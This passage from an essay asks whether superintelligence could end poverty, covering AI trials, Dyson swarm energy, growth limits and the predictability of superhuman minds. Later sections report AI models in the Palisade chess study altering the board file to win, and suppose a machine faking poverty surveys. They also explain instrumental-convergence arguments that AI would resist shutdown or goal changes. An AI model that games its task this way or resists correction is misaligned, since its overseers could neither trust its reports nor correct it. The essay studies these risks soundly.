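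Nicholas Otis and colleagues tested AI advice more directly in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023). They randomly assigned 640 small business owners in Kenya to receive either a standard business guide or an AI mentor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, the mentor made no detectable difference to business performance over the following months. Owners whose businesses were doing well at the start improved by about 15 per cent, while those who were struggling did about 8 per cent worse. Judging by the message logs, the struggling owners had asked about much harder problems.

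This result is discouraging for anyone who thinks cheap intelligence will automatically help the poorest. GPT-4 is far behind today's systems, and a better model might well give better advice. Still, a shopkeeper with no cash can't follow advice to buy more stock, and cutting prices can ruin one whose margins are already thin. Staff at the Nairobi clinics also needed coaching before their AI tool made much difference. The World Bank thinks many developing countries now have plenty of AI pilots and that the harder task is finding out which ones work.

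### How to find out

Researchers could test whether money or intelligence does more to reduce poverty and hunger by dividing several hundred villages at random into four groups. One group would receive cash, another would receive AI services that cost the same per family, a third would split the same budget between the two, and the last would receive nothing until the trial ended. After two or three years, the researchers would count how many families still lived below $3 a day and how many had gone hungry. If AI services reduced poverty as much as cash, that would be good evidence that a lack of knowledge keeps people poor. If cash did much better, Sen's explanation would look stronger. Researchers would need to repeat the trial as the models improved.

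In *End of extreme poverty*, Karlan, Blumenstock and Youssoufou (2026) called for a "decisive test" of whether cash payments can end extreme poverty. *Global Action Against Extreme Poverty*, Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of what appears to be the same proposal, points out that most earlier programmes covered only some communities, so there is little evidence about payments across an entire country. A national programme would show whether prices rise, whether the currency becomes too strong and whether officials can prevent corruption, but not whether rich countries would pay every year.

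A village trial cannot show what full automation would do to wages, but economists could track how many kilograms of the local staple food an unskilled worker can buy with a day's pay, starting in the poorest countries. If machines cut the price of grain to a tenth and halved wages, the worker could buy five times as much, and the optimists would be right even though wages had fallen. If the price fell by only a third while wages halved, the worker could buy a quarter less in a richer world, which is roughly what happened to the labourers of Bengal. Economists would also have to count the people who could find no work, because a high daily wage would not help them.

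## Whether a planet's or a star's energy could be mastered

Machines that raised the world's output many times over would need far more energy. People who hope to climb the Kardashev scale expect a superintelligence to supply it, first by harnessing the energy of a planet and later that of a star. Two researchers have worked out a plan for capturing a star's energy.

### A plan for dismantling Mercury

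In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) described how people might turn the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm within decades. The two worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and wanted to know why no aliens seem to have reached us if crossing the universe is feasible. The title refers to the six hours a finished swarm would need to collect enough energy to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy.

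They called their method exploratory engineering. It asks what known physics allows and what people might plausibly build one day, without saying when. They assumed that people can eventually copy anything that happens in nature, including reproduction and intelligence, and that machines can take over any task that people can do. The plan, which appears in full only in the preprint, is a loop:

1. Robots build one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
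2. They use a tenth of the power to throw rock and metal into space with electromagnetic launchers. The rest goes on processing the material or is lost.
3. Factories turn half of the material into collectors, mostly iron mirrors that focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells. Making the collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years.
4. The collectors beam a third of the energy they receive back to Mercury, where the robots use it to launch more material.

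Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that the robots would dismantle the planet in 31 years and 85 days, removing most of its mass in the last four years. The loop is fast because sunlight is so strong at Mercury's distance from the Sun, where one square kilometre receives about 9 gigawatts. A third of that is 3 gigawatts, and a tenth of those 3 gigawatts is enough to lift 34 kilograms a second, or about a million tonnes a year. That would make more than a hundred square kilometres of mirrors. The five-year wait therefore limits the speed of the whole job, which would take two or three centuries if the wait were fifty years.

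The required machinery is less plausible than the required energy. To remove half of Mercury in four years, the robots would have to lift more than a trillion tonnes every second, which is over ten times what humanity extracts from the Earth in a year. Armstrong and Sandberg accounted for the energy this takes, but did not separately count the launchers and factories the robots would also have to build.

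Heat is another problem, as The Quantum Milkman's *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* pointed out. If the swarm sent all the Sun's power to Mercury and that power turned into heat, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 °C to radiate it away. The most heat-resistant material known melts at about 3,700 °C, so the robots would have to work more slowly. The table assumes they waste as much energy as they use for lifting.

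| Hottest surface the launchers can stand | Time to lift the whole planet |
|---|---|
| 3,700 °C | about 50 years |
| 1,700 °C | about 850 years |
| 730 °C | about 14,000 years |

Heat rules out dismantling Mercury in 31 years, but it doesn't rule out a Dyson swarm, because the builders may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg spread half of Mercury's mass over the swarm, which would make the mirrors half a millimetre thick. They thought a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts, was more likely, and that would take only 0.1 per cent of Mercury's mass. Even if the robots wasted as much material again, they could lift it all in about 45 years without heating the surface above 730 °C, though the struts and heat engines would add to that time.

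### How fast robots could multiply

Altman imagined robots building more robots but gave no doubling time. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggested one in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. Finally, very small machines do the building and multiply much faster, as living things do. The essay estimates that the number of robots would double one to five times before their growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting at one doubling a year, the first nine doublings would take 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 years.

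In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) reached a similar starting rate from government statistics. He used 2017 tables of what each of 402 American industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into a tonne of aluminium. He treated robots and computer chips as goods the economy makes for itself, and calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could copy itself. Output would double about every year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra machines are of little use without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

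Binder assumed machines that can do any human job, but no other new technology. Starting from today's factories, he expected electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again. If it then kept doubling every two years, the first nine doublings would take twenty years.

Binder thought that tasks robots can't do would matter little. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Jones's weak-links argument uses the same arithmetic, but Binder drew a hopeful conclusion from it. Type I requires about 500 times humanity's present power. If the work grew in proportion to power, people could do at most one task in 500 by the time humanity reached Type I.

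A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double as fast as it claims, because making solar panels takes energy. A panel now takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it. If every panel's output went into making more panels, their number would double about every eight months. If half of it went to mines, robots and everything else, doubling would take sixteen months. Better smelters would not shorten these times much. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, chemistry sets a minimum of a few megajoules to a few tens of megajoules per kilogram for most materials, and bulk industry is already fairly close to it. A superintelligence would gain more by designing thinner panels. Doubling in one or two years looks physically possible for a fully automated economy, but doubling in days would require something quite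 unlike today's panels.

### How long Type I would take

A 500-fold increase is about nine doublings, since 2⁹ = 512. The time this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth in power use | Time to reach Type I |
|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 9 years |
| Doubling every two years | 18 years |
| 2.3 per cent a year | 270 years |
| 2 per cent a year | 310 years |
| 1 per cent a year | 620 years |
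| 2.44×10¹¹ watts a year | 41,000 years |

On his blog, Do the Math, the physicist Tom Murphy chose the growth rate of 2.3 per cent because it multiplies energy use by about ten every century. He calculated that at that rate people would need the Sun's entire output within 1,400 years. In the last row, humanity adds the same amount of power every year instead of the same percentage.

In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) compared linear and exponential growth with world energy figures from 1965 to 2024. A straight line that rises by 2.44×10¹¹ watts a year matched the data as well as an exponential curve that rises by 2.01 per cent a year. The data are therefore consistent with reaching Type I in three centuries if growth is exponential, or in four hundred centuries if it is linear.

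Gurovich's statistics reject only particular rates of exponential growth, although he claims a "statistical falsification of exponential energy growth" in his subtitle. Actual growth of about 2 per cent a year was faster than the 1 per cent Kardashev had assumed as a cautious figure, and slower than the 3 to 4 per cent in a projection he also cited. Gurovich rejects exponential growth itself for a physical reason, that the waste heat would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable. This is a good reason to doubt that such growth could continue on Earth, but a much weaker reason to doubt it in space, and he concedes that expansion beyond the planet could change the result. He also objects that steady growth allows no years of decline, such as 2009 and 2020, but someone who forecasts 2 per cent a year over three centuries means an average.

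Jiang and Das (2025), in *From Earthbound to Stars*, predicted that humanity could reach Type I by about 2271. They fitted a curve to past renewable energy and assumed that nuclear power would grow by 1.04 or 1.57 per cent a year. Their results contradict each other, because with the faster nuclear growth humanity reaches 2.03×10¹⁷ watts in 2271 but 10¹⁶ watts, a threshold one-twentieth as high, only in about 2636. The higher threshold is also more than all the sunlight that falls on the Earth. By their formula, renewable energy alone would pass 10¹⁶ watts around 2256, but only if it kept growing by about 4 per cent a year until then.

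An earlier forecast, on which Jiang also worked, put the date between 2333 and 2404 by extending a straight line through past values of K. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *2060*, objected that because K is logarithmic, a straight line in K means exponential growth in watts, whereas they found energy use growing roughly linearly. They expected humanity to use about 3×10¹³ watts in 2060, which gives K = 0.7474, and thought Type I might take millennia on the present course. But they used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can't predict a value higher than those it learned from, so it would miss an industrial explosion even if one were coming. None of these forecasts accounts for machines that build machines.

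### The waste heat of a Type I civilisation

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. If people released 10¹⁶ watts on the Earth's surface, the extra heat would be

10¹⁶ W ÷ 5.1×10¹⁴ m² ≈ 20 watts per square metre

The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, so the total would rise to 260, and the planet would warm until it radiated that much. Radiated heat increases with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so the temperature would rise by a factor of

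(260 / 240)^(1/4) ≈ 1.02

The Earth's surface averages about 15 °C, or 288 degrees above absolute zero. Two per cent of 288 is nearly 6 degrees.

The true figure would probably be higher, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker sea and ground. Climate scientists expect a doubling of carbon dioxide, which traps a little under 4 watts per square metre, to warm the Earth by about 3 degrees. If waste heat had the same effect per watt, a Type I civilisation would warm the Earth by about 15 degrees. This extrapolation is rough, but even 6 degrees would be disastrous.

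People now release only about 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, so it hardly features in discussions of climate change. Five doublings would eventually warm the planet by about one degree, and the next four would cause the rest of the warming. On Binder's schedule, the fifth doubling would come about twelve years after robots began to take over industry. He considered shortages of oil and minerals and the climate effects of burning fossil fuels, but not the limit set by waste heat.

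Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, used simple models to estimate how long an Earth-like planet could support a civilisation whose energy use kept growing. They found that with growth of about 1 per cent a year, the planet would become uninhabitable within roughly a thousand years. This is plausible because after about 880 years at that rate, humanity's waste heat would equal all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

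Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, separated the warming caused by greenhouse gases from the warming caused by the heat that energy use releases, and argued that the second would limit the world economy even after people stopped emitting carbon. But a limit on energy limits output only if each dollar of output requires some minimum amount of energy. People could keep getting richer without releasing more heat if they kept getting more out of each joule, as they did with electric lamps. The disagreement over limits to growth is old, and is often between natural scientists who point to finite resources and economists who point to rising productivity. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, built simple models of both the economy and the planet to give the two sides a common framework.

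The same is true of computing. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) treats waste heat as proportional to the scale and speed of computation, but this holds only while efficiency stays the same. A chip that does ten times as much per joule gives off a tenth of the heat for the same work. The heat from AI is also tiny so far. The 110 gigawatts that data centres may use in 2030 would add 0.0002 watts per square metre, about a ten-thousandth of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have put into the air.

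### Moving the heat into space

Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels add heat that the Earth would not otherwise have to shed. A solar panel in a desert uses sunlight that would mostly have warmed the sand, so it adds heat only to the extent that it is darker than the sand. But the Earth is too small to supply a Type I civilisation this way. About 9×10¹⁶ watts of sunlight reach the surface. Panels that turned a fifth of it into electricity would have to cover more than half the planet, including the oceans. At twice that efficiency, they would still cover an area about equal to all the land.

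Satellites could collect sunlight and beam the energy down, but most of that sunlight would otherwise have missed the Earth, so it would warm the planet just as nuclear power does. Engineers could cancel this warming by placing the collectors between the Earth and the Sun and blocking about 8 per cent of the light. Crops everywhere would then grow under a dimmer Sun, and whoever ran the collectors would control the climate.

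Using the energy in space and sending back only the results would be simpler. That suits computing, whose results weigh nothing, much better than farming or steelmaking. The machines would still have to radiate away their heat. A flat radiator at 27 °C emits about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so getting rid of 10¹⁶ watts would take 11 million square kilometres of radiators, slightly more than the area of Canada. Doubling the radiators' absolute temperature would cut that area to a sixteenth, but they would then run at over 300 °C, which ordinary chips can't survive.

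Nobody could launch all this from the Earth. At the 100 kilowatts per tonne that Musk assumed for his satellites, 10¹⁶ watts would require 100 billion tonnes, about as much material as humanity extracts in a year. Starship, carrying 100 tonnes per flight, would have to fly a billion times. Builders would need to use material from the Moon or the asteroids. Escaping the Moon takes about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram that escaping the Earth does, and lunar rock contains plenty of silicon, aluminium and iron, but very little carbon. Chip factories on Earth also depend on thousands of suppliers. NASA had a design for a self-replicating lunar factory in 1980, but nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, even on Earth. A superintelligence would help most with this part of the plan, because the difficulty is largely in the design.

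### Whether more energy makes people better off

Robert Gray, who spent years searching for radio signals from other civilisations, calculated that humanity used about 2,300 watts per person in 2015, 23 times what a resting human body needs. He remarked that "maybe we haven't gone all that far". The average is now about 2,400 watts, or 76 gigajoules a year. A Type I civilisation with today's population of 8.2 billion would have about 1.2 million watts per person.

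People don't appear to need anything close to a planet's or a star's energy to live well. In *Human well-being and per capita energy use* (2022), Robert Jackson of Stanford University and his colleagues compared energy use in 140 countries between 1971 and 2018 with nine measures, including life expectancy, infant mortality, food supply, access to electricity and happiness. In poor countries the measures generally improved steeply as people used more energy. They then levelled off at between 10 and 75 gigajoules per person a year, depending on the measure. The average American used 284. Today's world average would be just enough for everyone to come close to the best results on every measure, if people shared it equally and nothing else held them back.

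Those are large conditions. A comparison between countries also can't prove that energy caused the improvements, because rich countries use more energy and also have better hospitals. But it is hard to explain why the improvements level off if energy keeps making people healthier and happier without limit.

Another approach is to add up the energy a decent life requires. In *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020), Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues listed needs such as adequate food, a home at a comfortable temperature, clean water, health care, schooling, transport and a phone, and calculated the energy needed to supply them with the most efficient technology available. The result was about 15 gigajoules per person a year in 2050. This counts energy as it reaches the user, after losses in power stations and refineries, so it should be compared with a present average of a little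 over 50 gigajoules rather than 76. For ten billion people it comes to about 4.7×10¹² watts, roughly what Kardashev thought humanity was using in 1964.

The poorest people need much more energy than they have now, but raising everyone on Earth to the American level of energy use would take only about 7.4×10¹³ watts. That would raise K from 0.73 to 0.79. Reaching Type I would still require more than a hundred times as much power.

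Enthusiasts can reply that past data show only what people did with energy at past prices. If energy were nearly free, people would find new uses for it, and some would be very valuable:

- Desalinating seawater takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Replacing all the fresh water that people now take from rivers, lakes and wells would need about 1.6×10¹² watts, 8 per cent of present power use.
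- Removing carbon dioxide from the air takes roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours a tonne with present methods. Removing as much as people emit each year would need about 9×10¹² watts, nearly half of present power use.
- Growing all the world's food indoors under lamps would need about 9×10¹³ watts, if 1 per cent of the electricity ended up as edible calories. That would free most farmland for forests and wildlife.

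This is a good argument for much cheaper energy, and it shows that the levelling off in Jackson's data need not be permanent. But all three together would need only about 10¹⁴ watts, a hundredth of Type I. Of the uses proposed so far, only computing and large-scale building in space could easily take up the rest. Whether reaching Type I would benefit people depends on what the computers worked out, which the scale does not measure.

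Gurovich proposes to account for how well a civilisation uses its energy by dividing the world's power by the rate at which computers on the Bitcoin network make the calculations that secure the network. His measure improved by fourteen powers of ten between 2009 and 2024, while the world's power supply grew by about 30 per cent. Most of the improvement came from more and better bitcoin-mining machines, so the measure is at least as poor a guide to welfare as watts are.

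### Searches for Dyson swarms

If anyone has already built a Dyson swarm, astronomers might find it by the infrared glow that Dyson described. The star would also look too faint in visible light, because the swarm would block much of it. Dust around a young star or a distant galaxy behind an ordinary star can have a similar effect, so a strange infrared glow needs further investigation.

Astronomers have not confirmed any Dyson swarms so far. In 2009 Richard Carrigan published a search of about 11,000 infrared sources that the IRAS satellite had recorded in 1983. He found only a few weak candidates. Jason Wright of Pennsylvania State University and his colleagues searched about 100,000 galaxies for ones full of swarms, and found none that seemed to give off more than 85 per cent of their starlight as waste heat.

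In 2024 Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million objects and found seven faint red stars with more infrared light than they could easily explain. Other astronomers soon noticed radio sources close to three of the seven, and suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared light. Sharper radio images of one of them later supported this. Vidal and colleagues repeat a rule of the field that a search for aliens should produce something interesting even if it finds none. Suazo's search did, although nobody has fully explained all seven stars.

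This record is weak evidence about whether swarms are possible. Civilisations may be very rare, or they may have no wish to enclose their stars. Gurovich suggests that no civilisation's energy use grows fast enough for long enough, but this assumes that sixty years on one planet are typical of the galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan makes the absence of swarms more puzzling. By their estimate, civilisations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now if they had set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light. If swarms are as easy to build as they thought, civilisations able to build them must be extremely rare or almost never want to.

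The surveys would also have missed small swarms. Suazo's team looked for swarms that covered at least a tenth of their star. If a civilisation had captured a millionth of its star's output, the level Musk mentions first, the star would have looked ordinary to them.

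## Whether a far superior mind can be predicted

Astronomers who search for Dyson swarms have to guess what a civilisation far ahead of humanity would want with a star's energy. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to end poverty has to make a similar guess about a machine that nobody has built. Some writers think such guesses are worthless, because people cannot foresee what a much greater mind will do. If they are right, nobody has good grounds to expect a superintelligence to end poverty, however well the laboratories, taxes and solar panels might work.

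### Vinge's wall and Kardashev's disc

Vinge ran into the problem as a novelist. He wanted to write about the first human with an artificially amplified mind, and once tried a similar story. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge's account opens *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI.

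By 1993 Vinge thought other science fiction writers were having the same trouble. They felt "an opaque wall across the future", he wrote. They could once place the unknowable millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations put it in the near future. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after the singularity, he could offer only an analogy with the rise of humankind.

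Vinge did not stick to this strictly. In the same essay he predicted that strongly superhuman minds would communicate far faster than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He could hardly have known that if nothing about such minds were predictable. As a novelist, he also had to supply his character's thoughts, whereas a forecaster needs to predict only the results of thinking.

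Kardashev had a similar worry about his own subject. In a conference paper, *On the Inevitability and the Possible Structures of Supercivilizations* (1985), he wrote that predictions over astronomical spans of time seem like science fiction, and that specific calculations seem possible only for civilisations at a technological stage similar to ours. His remark is hard to reconcile with treating his scale as a timetable for humanity.

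He built models of advanced civilisations anyway, because he reasoned that future discoveries may add to the known laws of nature but will not abolish them. He designed a spinning disc for a civilisation that controls a whole galaxy. It would have a radius of about 39 light-years, be 860 metres thick at the centre and glow in the infrared at 27 °C. He could calculate these figures because gravity and heat constrain every builder, but he could not calculate what the inhabitants would do there or whether any of them would go hungry. The design also relied on his assumption that civilisations always face problems that demand activity on a larger scale. That is a guess about what they want, and physics does not support it or rule it out.

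### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to turn the intuition into a proof. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argued by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as smart as it is.
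4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers therefore gave up the ability to foresee its exact moves when they made it better at chess than they were.

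But the proof rules out only perfect prediction. Grandmasters often choose the same move as a strong chess program and still lose to it, because the few moves they miss decide the game. A person might likewise foresee most of what a superintelligence does and miss only the actions that matter. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict better than chance. He suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but he gives no measurements to support this.

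The proof also needs to assume that the person has no help from a machine, a restriction that Arbital includes and Yampolskiy leaves out. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue can learn its next move by running the copy, without getting any better at chess. Running a copy would be much less useful for predicting a machine that acts in the world, because the copy would need the same information as the original before the original had received it.

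Yampolskiy quotes several people who disagree with him. Bostrom, commenting on Vinge, thought that people could predict some things beyond the singularity with reasonable confidence. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences to behave in ways that economists could partly predict. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people can at least rule out whatever the laws of physics forbid. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied simple computer models whose details nobody can work out without running them, and found that the large-scale behaviour of some of them follows simpler rules. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain in Nairobi on a particular day next year, but April will almost certainly be wetter than August.

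Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible, but that people can still make AI safer. Complete safety is also impossible for nearly everything else people make, including medicines. It is more useful to ask which large-scale facts about a superintelligence can be predicted even if its individual actions can't, just as we can expect April in Nairobi to be rainy without knowing which days will be wet.

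### The program that checks for harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Manuel Alfonseca, a computer scientist in Madrid, and five co-authors proved that no checker can always decide correctly, for every program and the data it will receive, whether running the program will harm people. They used the theory of computation, building on Turing's 1936 proof about whether programs eventually stop.

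1. Suppose the checker exists.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if T stops, and only if T stops.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. This would work for every T and every I, so the checker would do what Turing proved impossible. The checker cannot exist.

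The proof is sound, but little of it concerns intelligence. The same steps show that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary phone app will cause harm. Alfonseca and his co-authors acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee and are confident, for practical purposes, that these programs are safe. They apply the result to a superintelligence by assuming that it can run any program and may receive any input.

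A problem with no general solution can still be solved in particular cases, as one of the paper's examples shows. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols among all the programs of a given size that eventually stop. In 2016 nobody knew whether the best five-state program yet found, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver for its size. About forty other programs seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online group that included many amateurs proved that the known program was the busy beaver. No general method exists, so the group found arguments for the hard cases one at a time.

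The proof also does not rule out a checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. Such a checker would fail the second condition, but it would never approve a harmful program. It might also reject nearly every useful one.

Engineers already prove that certain restricted programs are safe, for instance in train scheduling, but Alfonseca and his co-authors think that epidemics, poverty and climate change are too complex for such restrictions. They assert this without proof, and it is doubtful for medicine. People could leave the machine unverified, connect it only to a screen, and check what it produces. Doctors can test a drug on patients no matter what designed it. The approach works less well for economic policy, because a country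 cannot test a new tax system on a small group of volunteers.

### The dilemma

Replacing the harmful step in the proof with one that ends poverty shows, by the same reasoning, that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will end poverty. The formal result is as limited as before, but it illustrates a difficulty for singularitarians. If people cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, they cannot predict that it will feed anyone. Singularitarians who do predict this must accept that foresight does not fail beyond the singularity, and they should explain how they know what the superintelligence will do.

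Yudkowsky ran into this problem in a 1996 essay, where he called smarter beings incomprehensible but still promised an end to world hunger. People who are certain that a superintelligence would kill everyone face the same problem, because complete ignorance about a mind is no more a reason for fear than for hope.

Amodei's version of the hope largely avoids the dilemma because the minds in his "country of geniuses" would do recognisable scientific work. People have some idea what a very good biologist would do with a laboratory and a list of diseases, but much less idea what a mind would do if it exceeded theirs as much as theirs exceeds a dog's. Hopes that depend on a mind of that kind, such as rebuilding a planet, are therefore the hardest to defend as predictions.

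### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky offered a better answer in a 2008 essay, where he described "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty. As an agent becomes more capable, an observer becomes less sure what it will do next but more sure of the outcome.

Chess ratings make the idea precise. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

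E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 per cent |
| 200 | 76 per cent |
| 400 | 91 per cent |
| 800 | 99 per cent |

With an 800-point advantage, the exponent is −2, so E = 1 / 1.01, or about 99 per cent. Over a hundred games, the stronger player might win 98 and draw two. Someone who has never played chess can make this forecast from the two players' ratings without being able to name a single move. The gap between the best human player and the best programs is very roughly this large, although they are rated on separate lists.

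Predicting the result does not depend on predicting the moves. Arbital shows this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and its opponent, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a probability of 5 per cent. RandomBlue chooses its moves at random, using the opponent's probabilities. The opponent's prediction for the next move is then the same for both programs, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

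If Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought was poor, it has probably found something he missed, and he should expect to lose sooner, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. The opponent's expectations differ because he believes that Deep Blue chooses its moves to win and chooses them well.

### What the chess example leaves out

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can know anything about a smarter mind, but it works only because everyone knows what Deep Blue is for. Suppose there is a probability p that the stronger player is trying to win, and otherwise it is trying to lose. A player that strong can lose whenever it likes, so its expected score is about

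0.99 × p

If p is 90 per cent, the forecast is 89 per cent, and if p is 50 per cent, it is about 50 per cent. Doubling the rating advantage to 1,600 points raises the 0.99 to 0.9999 but barely changes either forecast. Once a machine is strong enough, nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about its goal, and making it even stronger does not help anyone predict the result.

The result must also be achievable. A superintelligence could only draw with a careful child at noughts and crosses, and Arbital notes that a game can be too simple for superhuman play to be possible. Ending poverty is not simple, but intelligence may not be able to solve some parts of the problem, such as a government that prefers to keep its food aid for its supporters. Chess ratings summarise the results of many games, but there is no similar record from which to rate machines at ending poverty, since none has ended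 even one famine.

Chess also has rules that limit how a player may win. In 2025 the research group Palisade told several AI models to win against a powerful chess program. Some of them, including OpenAI's o1-preview, sometimes altered the file that recorded the position instead of outplaying their opponent. An observer could have correctly predicted that the models would try to win and still wrongly expected them to play a fair game. A machine told to eliminate extreme poverty could similarly reduce the official count by altering the household surveys.

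### Whether intelligence brings good goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. If this is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily have good goals, so people would have reason to find out its goals in advance. A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and scores each resulting position. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program uses the same search, just as skilfully, to find the surest ways to lose.

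Some philosophers reject the thesis because they believe that moral truths exist and that a sufficiently clever mind would discover them and want to act on them. On this view, it would see that a child's hunger is bad and try to prevent it. Defenders of the thesis answer that a mind can know something is bad without wanting to prevent it. A skilled torturer, for example, understands pain better than most people and uses that understanding to cause it. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether anyone can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without being at all reluctant to do it, so a forecast for the world's poor should not depend on the answer.

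Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon made a different objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argued that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that surpasses people at everything would also surpass them at thinking about which goals are worth having. But a machine that could have any goal is intelligent only in the narrower sense of being good at achieving the goals it already has. The objection weakens the picture of a brilliant machine that pursues a foolish goal without questioning it, but it does not make the machine's behaviour easier to predict, since nobody knows what the machine would conclude if it did question its goals.

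The orthogonality thesis is also weaker than it may sound, because it concerns only which minds are possible. Breeders can produce dogs of almost any temperament, but one can't infer from this whether the dog next door bites, and would instead ask how its owner trained it.

### What almost any goal requires

Some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even if its goal is unknown. According to the idea of instrumental convergence, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out in 2008 and Bostrom developed, very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A machine whose goal is to eradicate malaria and one whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi will both fail if somebody switches them off. Both could use more computers, money and energy. Both also have a reason to stop people from changing their goals, because a machine that no longer had the goal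 of eradicating malaria would do less to achieve it.

Arbital explains the idea with the example of people finding a giant alien machine. They might recognise that its cables carried electricity efficiently and conclude that something intelligent had designed it, without learning what the electricity was for. Anyone who discovered a Dyson swarm would be in the same position. Because energy is useful for almost everything, a rise up the Kardashev scale is among the easier things to predict about a superintelligence with large ambitions, but it would be almost no evidence of whether the superintelligence was helping anyone.

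Even these predictions are less secure than they look. Bostrom's example of a confident prediction was a wave of colonisation through space. In his 1985 paper, Kardashev listed six scenarios for the development of civilisations and gave the complete colonisation of space a probability of zero, because colonists should already have reached the Earth and there is no evidence of them. He gave 60 per cent to a future in which civilisations gather in one compact place. The two men reached opposite conclusions even though both reasoned about what advanced minds would find useful.

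Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose, for example, that a machine can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, the chance that the top-ranked outcome is one of the three is 3/4. If staying on offers 99 outcomes instead of three, the chance is 99 per cent. Most random goals therefore give the machine a reason to stay on.

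The weakness is the assumption that goals are random. Developers do not choose goals at random, and Turner has since warned against applying his theorems about perfectly optimal agents to the systems that training produces. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that even randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards keeping its options open and preserving its desires, but he found no such bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources.

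Yampolskiy goes much too far in the other direction when he calls these intermediate goals universal and suggests that they all reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. A machine whose only goal was to sort one list and stop would not need such a drive. Instrumental convergence is a reasonable guess about machines with large, open-ended goals. Ending poverty everywhere is such a goal, so even a machine that really had this goal might resist being switched off before achieving it.

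### Whether training can fix the goal

The obvious reply is that developers shape what their machines want. They train a model on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward it for behaviour they approve of. The goals of a superintelligence made this way would be much closer to human wishes than a goal drawn at random. Bostrom similarly suggested, in his comment on Vinge, that people might predict the world after the singularity by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence would have. That is a good method if the creators succeed in giving the machine their values.

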